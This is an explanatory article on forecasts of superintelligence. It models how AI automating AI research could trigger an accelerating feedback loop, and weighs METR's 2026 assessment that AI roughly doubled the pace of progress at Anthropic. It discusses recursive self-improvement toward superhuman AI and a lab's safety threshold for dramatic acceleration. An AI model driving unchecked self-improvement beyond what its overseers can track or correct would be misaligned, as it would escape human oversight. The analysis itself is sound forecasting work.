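That rule turns Altman's couple of years into a date between early 2028 and early 2032, and Hassabis's two to three years into one between late 2028 and late 2035. These forecasts are much longer than the ones the rule came from, so it may not apply to them. Altman's phrase "early versions of true superintelligence" is also so vague that he could claim success with very different systems.

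Company leaders also know things that outsiders don't, since they see their newest models first. The AI Futures Project argues that if nobody inside the companies believed AI could automate coding by 2029, that would be a fairly good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some of them do believe it is some evidence for it. The project gives this only a little weight, because many other researchers expect it to take longer.

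Outsiders can have motives too. The AI Futures Project used its November forecast to call for a pause in frontier AI development, and early dates make that call more urgent. However, in December 2025 it published much later dates just as prominently, even though they weakened its case.

### What benchmark forecasts can't settle

People who disagree about superintelligence mostly don't disagree enough about benchmarks for a good benchmark record to be strong evidence about superintelligence. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the predictions of 421 people. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning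 problems, but too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified and too pessimistic about Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks.

Those who expected such machines by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected them later. The later group's forecasts were very slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be chance.

Lifland and Erdil disagree much more about what benchmark scores mean than about what the scores will be. Lifland treats benchmarks as a reasonable guide to how far AI is from full automation. Erdil thinks they are a weaker guide, so he could agree with Lifland about every score for the next two years and still expect full automation a decade later. The tasks in RE-Bench, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many jobs going on at once.

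Suppose someone gives early and late superintelligence equal odds, then sees a benchmark result that had a 50% chance on the early view and a 40% chance on the late one. That result raises the probability of early superintelligence from 50% to about 56%. Ten independent results like this would raise it to about 90%. But AI benchmark scores tend to rise together, so ten good scores may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

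Evidence about real use might be more informative, but it is mixed. Epoch AI's forecasters expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and only about 0.6% did.

The forecasts for 2027 will be a better test, because people disagree about them sharply. Suppose one person gives TED-AI a 65% chance of arriving before 2028 and another gives it 10%. If it arrives, the evidence will favour the first person by 6.5 to 1, but if it doesn't, it will favour the second by only about 2.6 to 1. The 10% forecast would have an even smaller advantage over one of 35%. If the companies have deliberately slowed down by then, TED-AI's absence will be even weaker evidence.

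## How could automated AI research produce superintelligence within a few years?

Most published arguments for superintelligence before 2030 rely on the same mechanism, in which AI takes over the research that improves AI, the improved AI does that research faster or better, and progress speeds up until something limits it.

### From Good's argument to a feedback loop

Good's 1965 argument gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but it doesn't establish how much better each one would be or how long it would take to design. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better, which designs one that is 5% better than itself, and each later gain is half the previous one. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would be more than about 21% better than the first. An intelligence explosion requires machines to get better at designing their successors faster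 than further improvements get harder to find.

Davidson (2026), a researcher at the think-tank Forethought, describes the process as a loop in *Updates from METR report*. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which raises the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable AI. Davidson asks whether this loop is strong enough to keep speeding up even if an AI company gets no more chips. Chip factories take years to build, but a company can install better software on its existing chips at once. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of an AI or train a more capable one.

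Davidson also distinguishes the claim that AI will soon do all AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. People often conflate the two, but someone could accept the first and reject the second.

### Labour and compute

AI researchers spend much of their time running experiments, so research needs computing power as well as labour. Economists often describe such a mixture with a *Cobb–Douglas function*. If *L* is labour and *C* is the compute available for experiments, then

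rate of research progress = *L*^*a* × *C*^(1 − *a*),

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of labour. Doubling both inputs always doubles the rate. With equal weights (*a* = ½), ten times the labour on the same compute gives only √10, or about 3.2, times the progress. A hundred times the labour gives ten times the progress.

Cotra (2026) uses this function in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* to calculate how much AI would have to help researchers for overall AI progress to double. Effective compute grows through both training compute and better software. If each normally supplies half of the growth, and training compute keeps to its old pace, software has to improve three times as fast to double total growth. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for some uncertainty.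 With equal weights, labour must then be multiplied by the square of that factor, or four to nine.

Even that isn't enough for long, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that after several months at double speed, the labour uplift needed would be about tenfold. This means each researcher would do ten days' work in one day, which is different from having nine extra colleagues. Cotra's uplift is therefore closer to speed superintelligence than to collective superintelligence.

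The Cobb–Douglas function implies that enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, which may not be true. At the other extreme, if only compute mattered, extra AI researchers would achieve nothing and there would be no feedback loop. The AI Futures Project uses a formula between the two, in which extra labour helps but compute eventually sets a ceiling. Its forecasters are very unsure how high the ceiling is. Their 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times.

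### When does progress keep speeding up?

The most important number is usually called *r*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If *S* is software efficiency and *R* is cumulative research effort, *S* is proportional to *R*^*r*.

In the simplest case, compute is fixed, a thousand AIs working in parallel get exactly a thousand times as much done as one, and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months. Research effort per month is then proportional to software efficiency, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research.

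With *r* = 2, cumulative effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, for efficiency to double. Each doubling therefore needs 1.41 times as much new research as the one before. But the AIs work twice as fast as they did during the previous doubling, so each doubling takes 1.41 ÷ 2, or about 0.71, times as long. The doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 3 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to about 20 months.

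With *r* = 0.7, each doubling needs 2^(1/0.7), or 2.69, times as much research as the last. The research goes only twice as fast, so each doubling takes 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster only if *r* is greater than 1.

| *r* | First three doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain |
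|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years |
| 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 3 years |
| 2 | 6, 4.2, 3 | 20 months |

In practice, the series of doublings for *r* = 2 could not finish as it does on paper, because the eleventh doubling would have to take less than six days, which is shorter than a large training run. Any given piece of thinking must also require some minimum amount of computation, which limits how far efficiency can improve. A real explosion would therefore slow down at some point, and the important question is how far it would get before then.

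The acceleration also depends heavily on the assumption about parallel work. Suppose that doubling the number of AIs multiplies their output by only 1.41, because they duplicate one another's efforts. With *r* = 2, each doubling still needs 1.41 times as much research as the last, but the research now goes only 1.41 times as fast. Every doubling therefore takes six months, and progress doesn't accelerate. The AI Futures Model's standard penalty for parallel coding work is about this large. Software that makes each AI faster or cleverer, instead of making it cheaper to run more of them, avoids the penalty, so the kind of improvement researchers find matters a good deal.

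### How large is *r*?

In principle, we can estimate *r* by comparing the historical growth rates of software efficiency and cumulative research effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort doubles, *r* is about 1.6. If effort also triples, *r* is 1. But nobody has a good measure of research effort. Counting researchers ignores how able they are, and counting spending mixes their salaries with the cost of their experiments.

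In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated *r* from trends in how much compute AI needs to reach a fixed level of performance, then adjusted for complications such as those above. Their estimates for *r* when AI takes over AI research ranged from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. The possible outcomes therefore range from growth that fades to growth that accelerates much more sharply than in the 20-month series.

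They simulated many possible futures, varying *r*, how much software progress would speed up as soon as AI took over (from about 2 to 32 times), and how far software could improve before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years' worth would.

The initial speed-up matters as much as *r*. If software efficiency now triples every year, it doubles about every seven and a half months. An eightfold speed-up would cut the first doubling to just under a month. With *r* = 1.2, ten doublings would then take about six months. Those doublings would multiply efficiency roughly a thousandfold, which equals three years' progress if effective compute normally grows tenfold a year.

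Progress can be very fast even when the loop isn't strong enough to sustain itself. With the same eightfold speed-up and *r* = 0.7, the first four doublings would take about six months, compared with two and a half years at the old pace. Growth would then fade, after a sixteenfold gain. Davidson makes the general point that automating AI research would make progress much faster even if it didn't accelerate afterwards.

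Patel recalls how much language models improved at mathematics in three years. In 2023 they couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school mathematics competition, in 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they solved a Millennium Prize problem. Three years' worth of gains on top of today's models could plausibly be enough for TED-AI, but the equations can't show that it would be, because they give only the size of the gain in effective compute, not what an AI with that much effective compute could do.

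The least certain input is the distance to the limits. Davidson and Houlden asked various people how far software might improve beyond the efficiency of the brain, and had others review the answers. When a reader objected to their range, Davidson agreed in the discussion of the paper that these estimates were "especially speculative" and that a much wider range would be reasonable, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range for *r* would also put more probability on a fizzle.

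In November 2026, Davidson raised his estimates somewhat after METR's report on Anthropic, mainly because AI seemed to be supplying much more research labour than he had expected at its level of capability. He still thought a shortage of compute for experiments could prevent an explosion, and wrote that "It could still go either way."

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project models the loop in much more detail. Its model tracks the leading company's training compute, experiment compute, human staff and AIs from month to month, and each month's progress changes how much the AIs help in the next. The forecasters run the model many times with different settings, and in most runs the majority of the progress comes from software. Some of the settings come from data, and they call the rest "intuitive guesses".

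#### Automating coding

The first stage ends with the automated coder, an AI that could replace every programmer. The model's original version extrapolated METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that AI can complete, until they reached a level the forecasters thought would be enough for this. It then moved the date later to account for slower growth in chips and staff, and earlier to account for the help that AI already gives its developers.

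It also allowed each doubling of the time horizon to come more easily than the last. The argument is that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. With Kokotajlo's settings in December 2025, replacing this assumption with steady doubling delayed the automated coder's predicted arrival by five years. If he also assumed the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, the delay shrank to about one year.

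Since August, Lifland and colleagues have preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers. They assume that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. They subtract one because an engineer with no AI has an uplift of one, so only the excess comes from AI. If uplift is 2 today, it will be 3 after one doubling, 5 after two and 9 after three.

In the model, AI that can do most of a programmer's work falls well short of a full replacement. If AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and the programmer did the other tenth at the usual speed, the job would go only ten times as fast. Automating the last tenth removes that limit, so the biggest gains come late. After that, the company's experiments become the bottleneck, and further improvements in coding matter less and less.

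#### Automating research taste

A company with unlimited coders can run its experiments very efficiently and still choose the wrong ones. In the second stage, AI gets better at choosing until it matches the best human researcher, which makes it an SAR. The model multiplies research taste by the number of experiments that the company can get through:

research effort = taste × experiment throughput.

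A median researcher has a taste of 1. Someone better than 99.9% of researchers, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.7, so their experiments are 3.7 times as valuable on average. The forecasters assume that taste rises by the same factor with each standard deviation. They checked this against a survey, but only twelve people answered it.

How long this stage lasts depends on how good the AI's taste is when the automated coder arrives, how quickly that taste improves, and how much the extra coding speeds up research in the meantime. To estimate the rate of improvement, the forecasters looked at how quickly AI has gone from ordinary to top human performance on other tasks.

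#### Self-improvement

In the third stage, the AIs do all of the research. Software efficiency *S* then grows according to

rate of change of *S* = *S*^(1 − *β*) × research effort,

where *β* measures how much harder each further improvement is to find. Let *m* be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. If *m* is greater than *β*, better taste alone is enough to make each doubling of research speed come sooner than the last, with no extra chips or coders. The forecasters call this a "taste-only singularity", though limits on intelligence would eventually stop it. The ratio *m*/*β* has the same role as *r* in the simple example.

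The AI Futures Project found a taste-only singularity in 38% of its runs with Lifland's settings. In the median case, improvements in taste alone would not produce an explosion, because each doubling would take 20% longer than the one before (an *r* of about 0.8). But growth in computing power and better coding also contribute, so many of the runs without a taste-only singularity still reach ASI, though more slowly. Outcomes range from reaching ASI a few months after SAR to an explosion that stalls until the company gets more chips.

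The *AI 2027* scenario used a simpler method that predicted faster progress. Its *Takeoff Forecast* lists milestones from a superhuman coder upwards. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimated how long human researchers would need without AI and how much AI would speed up the work. A gap that would take people eight years takes less than five months at 20 times the speed. In that model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last, equivalent to an *r* of about 2. The forecasters derived this *r* crudely, from their guess about the first gap. Only 17% of the newer model's runs were as aggressive.

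With Lifland's settings, the newer model gave a 26% chance of going from an automated coder to ASI in less than a year, and a 43% chance in less than three. He raised these to 30% and 60% based on his own judgement. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which could matter over three years. It also leaves out the possibility that companies with plenty of AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments. Finally, it assumes that training data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland thought that a more realistic treatment of data would probably delay the arrival of the automated coder a little.

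### Extending the trends of 2026

The November update that moved the project's forecasts to 2027 used several short calculations as well as the full model. For these calculations, Lifland and colleagues extrapolated recent measures of AI's contribution to AI research until each reached the level of an SAR.

| Method | What it extends | SAR date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
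| Labour uplift | Researchers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per capability point | The growing amount of extra research speed that comes with each point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's toy model | A loop strong enough to accelerate on software alone | Some time in 2027 |
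| Full model, filtered | Only the runs that match the speed-up METR found | February 2027 |

Most of the simple methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. The labour-uplift method may also err towards dates that are too early, because researchers may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The two dates for uplift per capability point come from different starting assumptions. If researchers' reports are accurate, the SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI contributed nothing a year earlier, the whole speed-up has happened since, so the trend is steeper and the date is July. Davidson's toy model assumes that an explosion will happen, so it isn't really a forecast of whether one will.

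The six methods give dates that agree to within about a year and a half. But nearly all of them start from the same few measurements at one company, so an error in those measurements would move most of the dates together. Each date is also a central estimate, and the uncertainty around it is wider than the differences between the dates.

The filtered model gives the earliest date and is the hardest to interpret. In a typical run that matches METR's figure, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, and later automation speeds up progress further. Such runs had been rare under any of the forecasters' settings. They are the runs to trust if the model's structure is right, but if it is wrong, they may match the present by accident and be a poor guide to 2027. Lifland and colleagues investigated why the figure was so unexpected under their model, but reported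 that they couldn't reach strong conclusions. When they also required the runs to match a smaller speed-up in May, the predicted dates became later.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

The equations depend on AI becoming as good as the best people at choosing research, but they don't show why it would. Patel offers an explanation based on AI's success in mathematics. Mathematicians care more about new concepts than about settling a long list of conjectures, but he thinks AI companies have the opposite priorities. They want methods that train better models at lower cost, and they don't much mind whether anyone understands why a method works. AI progress over the last 15 years needed little new theory. Working through random conjectures would have limited value in mathematics, but the equivalent in AI research could therefore be very valuable.

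His example is the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Its central component, called attention, lets a model draw directly on any earlier part of a text when it processes a word. Patel reports that Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, argues someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. Many researchers had already seen that attention could pass information across long sequences and allow more of the training to run in parallel. The remaining work was largely to combine existing ideas, a kind of work AI has recently done well in mathematics.

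The example benefits from hindsight, because researchers in 2015 also had many ideas that led nowhere. Still, a leading AI company may be able to afford a search for good combinations. A hundred promising ideas make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. At $1,000 per small test, testing every pair would cost about $5 million and every group of three about $162 million. An AI with even moderately good judgment about which combinations are promising could skip most of these tests.

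Testing ideas is harder in AI research than in mathematics, however. A proof checker gives a definite answer using almost no compute, so an AI can fail thousands of times and use little compute beyond its own thinking. In AI research, each failure also uses up experiment compute, and a method that works in a small model may not work in a large one. Patel's analogy is most convincing for well-defined goals, such as reaching the same score with less compute, and weaker for deciding which scores are worth improving.

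In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Nathan Lambert (2026), an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, fully agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run thousands of chips together. He expects this to make experiments far easier, so that good ideas matter more than good programming, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". In the AI Futures Model's terms, he expects the coding stage to go well but doesn't expect the later stages to follow automatically.

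### From the best researcher to superintelligence

Mowshowitz expects TED-AI or ASI to follow quickly once a company has an SAR. This forecast relies on two separate extrapolations, one from AI research to every other field and one from the human level to far beyond it.

The first assumes, as Tadepalli points out, that the step from SAR to TED-AI is just another milestone of AI research. If the AI Futures Model's rough conversion of research skill into general skill holds, anything that speeds up AI research also brings TED-AI closer. But an AI could be brilliant at designing training methods and still lack the data to become a good surgeon or diplomat. Many people with late forecasts expect this kind of obstacle. Faster AI research isn't evidence against their view, because they never disputed that AI research could speed up.

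Such an assumption can move the forecast by 20 months. *AI Takeoff*, by the LessWrong contributor ronbodkin (2026), adapts the AI Futures Project's approach by splitting research taste into two parts. The first is knowing which small-scale results will carry over to large models, which experiments can test. The second is knowing whether a better score reflects anything people really want, which is much harder to measure. If both improve by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, as in the original model, TED-AI arrives in June 2027. If the second improves by only half a standard deviation, TED-AI arrives in February 2029, which is still before 2030. Nobody has measured either rate well enough to choose between them.

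The model uses its taste curve to extrapolate beyond the human level. If an AI's taste improves by three standard deviations a year, it goes from the level of a median researcher to that of the best in a thousand in about a year. After two more years at the same pace, it reaches 9.3 standard deviations. It then meets the AI Futures Project's definition of a superintelligent AI researcher, because its lead over the best person is twice that person's lead over the median. If the curve continues unchanged, its experiments are about 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's. Automation would shorten this timeline considerably. The model bends the curve towards a limit at very high levels, but it doesn't treat the point where AI passes the best human differently.

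There are good reasons not to expect a barrier at that point, including the history of chess and Go. But the data behind the curve come from people and from AIs within the human range, so its shape above that range is a guess. Most AI research problems may have a best experiment that a top researcher would nearly always find, in which case extra taste would add little. Or there may be better experiments that no person would think of. The curve represents taste as a quantity that keeps rising, so it can describe an AI whose choices are 50 times as valuable as a median researcher's, but not whether a large enough team of median researchers could have made the same choices. Patel's forecast doesn't depend on the curve's shape above the human range, because he sets the bar at the best human experts.

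## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is almost certainly speeding up AI research at the leading companies, but estimates of the researchers' speedup differ by nearly a factor of ten. The difference matters because most forecasts that put an SAR in 2027 start from measurements of this speedup at one company, Anthropic. Anthropic let METR, the non-profit that measures AI time horizons, study its research from the inside.

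### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic for just over eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

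Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times the old pace. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team was not unanimous.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval, 1.5 to 2.8, covers only the uncertainty in each model's score.

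Anyone who builds such an index must also assume how much harder the last problems on a benchmark are than the first. The harder the last problems are, the bigger the advance from 85% to 95%. Brinsa reports that different assumptions about difficulty gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that most of them fitted the data about equally well. A figure of 1.1 would mean hardly any acceleration. The problem is growing because the best models now get nearly everything right on many of Anthropic's benchmarks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of publicly available models are also getting harder to measure.

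When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a rather slow period before late 2025, so an ordinary recovery would look like an acceleration.

Data from unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared, with progress at the old pace before and after, could explain the data from public models alone. The newer internal models continue the faster trend, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

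Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised the finding as Anthropic developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year ago. METR's conclusion is narrower, because it covers only tasks with a clear goal and a gradable result. Open-ended work can be very different from such tasks. In physics, for example, GPT-6 Astra solved nearly every set calculation but failed most open-ended projects.

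### Is AI the cause?

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress was measured at 1.9 times the old pace, so AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI alone would then speed up progress by a factor of about 1.7, which Lifland and colleagues also calculated.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but thought other non-AI factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas because AI sets them up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

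Progress has accelerated by this much before, and automated research was not the obvious cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index began rising 90% faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with heavier use of training by trial and error. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the new acceleration is in addition to the earlier one. But another new training method could have had a similar effect in 2025.

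Faster revenue growth is also weak evidence that AI is speeding up research. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined rate rose as Anthropic's share of the total grew, which could happen even if neither company's revenue growth sped up.

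METR had better evidence than this about the cause, but the public can't see most of it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check.

Bot Mutiny lists other reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust, though none of this is a reason to think it is wrong.

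Anthropic doesn't seem to have exaggerated the speed-up. According to Brinsa, its public report in August described a significant gain of less than twofold. The central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

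Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't see the unredacted report, thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic has crossed this threshold. Just before the report came out, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

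### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the researchers' speed, because their labour is only one of the inputs. Cotra estimates the researchers' speedup by squaring the required gain in algorithms, which gave four to nine times at first and perhaps ten by now. Anthropic's staff say they are about 12 times faster, which Cotra thinks is a surprisingly good match.

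The match is less impressive than it looks, because squaring magnifies any error in the starting figure. The table shows the results of Cotra's method for different overall speeds, assuming that algorithms normally supply two-thirds of progress and that AI caused all of the acceleration.

| Overall progress, compared with the old pace | Algorithmic progress needed | Labour uplift needed at first |
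|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.35 times | 5.5 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 times |

METR wouldn't have been surprised by either 1.3 or 3, so its findings are compatible with a twofold to sixteenfold uplift, even before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. A staff estimate of a twelvefold uplift falls within that range, but so do many other values.

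The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls in which staff used emoji to report how much the best internal model sped up their own work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for being too small and for asking questions that were too coarse and that people find hard to answer accurately.

People can also be right about their speed and still overestimate the benefit. A survey of AI users by METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately. If an engineer uses AI to make ten charts in an hour, and each used to take an hour, the engineer is working ten times as fast. But if only two of the charts were worth making, the useful gain is closer to twofold. People can also underestimate the benefit if AI lets them do more valuable work that takes just as long.

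Tadepalli reviewed METR's report in eight hours and thinks it would have taken him a full working week without AI. That is a fivefold speed-up, but on one short stretch of work that suited AI well. He also suspects that people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive wouldn't say it makes them 1,100% more productive, though the two mean the same thing.

### What would a company give up to keep its AI?

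A more careful way to define uplift is by what would be an equally good substitute for the AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt explains that a fourfold uplift would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical staff who worked four times as fast without it. They would have to be faster at meetings, reading and thinking as well as coding. Greenblatt considered a fourfold uplift very unlikely. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up overall progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's figure.

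In his first analysis, Tadepalli found that a sevenfold uplift would be enough for AI to speed up overall progress by about 1.6 times. Using Greenblatt's model, he later realised that a company with such an uplift would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up frontier AI. He suspects that Anthropic's researchers would disagree with both statements.

The 98% figure follows if a staff's useful output grows with the square root of its size. Matching a sevenfold speed-up would then take 49 times as many people, so the AI would be worth 48 of every 49 researchers. That assumption may not hold for staff cuts that large. The claim would still be startling if output rose in direct proportion to staff, because the AI would then be worth six of every seven researchers.

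Cotra seems willing to accept something like it. She writes that Anthropic probably couldn't have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people. If so, even a huge number of extra researchers would be a poor substitute for AI, and the 98% would be less absurd than it sounds.

OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or compute they would give up to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model. According to Tadepalli, the median answer was 40% of headcount or 30% of compute. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be a little higher.

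The survey result is compatible with an uplift of two or three, because GPT-5.2 was already useful. If it made researchers 1.5 times as fast as they would be without AI, and the newest models add another factor of 1.3, the total is about two. The respondents also all worked at OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff may get more from their models. But the gap between 1.3 and 12 is much too large for those differences to explain easily. People evidently give very different answers when they are asked what they would trade for the AI.

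### Could more experiments explain the acceleration?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli points out that it did not rule out faster growth in experiment compute, which he considers extremely likely. When AI makes researchers more productive, each extra chip for experiments becomes more valuable, so a sensible company would buy more chips or move some from other uses.

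In Greenblatt's model, algorithmic progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45.

Doubling experiment compute therefore makes algorithmic progress about 37% faster. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds of all progress, the overall pace rises by about 24%, which is Tadepalli's figure. Doubling compute also lowers the uplift needed to double overall progress from about 5.3 to 3.0, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

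That would not contradict METR's guess, which already attributes about a fifth of the acceleration to causes other than AI, but a larger increase would. If labour and experiment compute both became 2.5 times as large as the old trends predicted, algorithmic progress would be 2.5 times as fast, which is enough to double the overall pace with a labour uplift of only 2.5. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, concludes that such a proportional increase brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

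This is his best objection, because it fits the same measurements with a far more believable uplift. But it depends on what Anthropic did with its chips, and he hasn't seen the redacted evidence that METR used to compare explanations. It would also be reasonable to credit AI with both the extra labour and the extra experiments if Anthropic bought extra chips only because AI had made its researchers more productive, since neither would then exist without AI.

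The distinction matters most for predicting future progress. Anthropic can move a given chip to experiments only once, and new chips take time to make, so if extra experiments caused half of the acceleration, the company would find it much harder to double its pace again than if better AI had caused nearly all of it.

### Code and controlled experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold increase means for research, given that coding is only part of the job. He assumed that a line of code is worth as much as before, and every model he tried gave a researcher uplift of more than two from coding agents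 alone. If AI writes longer or less useful code than people did, the true figure would be lower.

A controlled experiment avoids relying on people's own estimates. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the more capable Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning program run faster. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, which is 1.8 times as fast.

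Everyone in the comparison used AI, so the total uplift on this task was presumably larger than 1.8. But the task was about as favourable to AI as research gets, because it had a fixed goal and a number that showed immediately whether a change helped. Choosing which program is worth the effort would be a better test of research taste.

An uplift of around two or more at Anthropic therefore seems likely. An uplift of ten would require that METR's central estimate is right, that AI caused most of the acceleration, and that experiment compute stayed near its trend. The polls that seem to confirm the higher figure are the weakest evidence.

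### What share of research does AI do?

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised Claude's work, and Anthropic used its own models' ratings to decide who had led each part.

The 26% figure is hard to reconcile with a twelvefold uplift. If Claude did 26% of the researchers' old work without taking any of their time, and gave no help with the rest, they would finish everything about 1.35 times as fast. To make them 12 times as fast, AI would also have to speed up the remaining 74% about ninefold. This comparison is rough because some of the work Claude leads may be extra work that nobody would otherwise have done.

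Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and is plausibly close to doing all of it by the end of that year. Claude's share of the research rose at least 26-fold in six months, which it can't do again, so any predicted date depends on how one expects the growth to slow. AI also probably took over the easiest work first.

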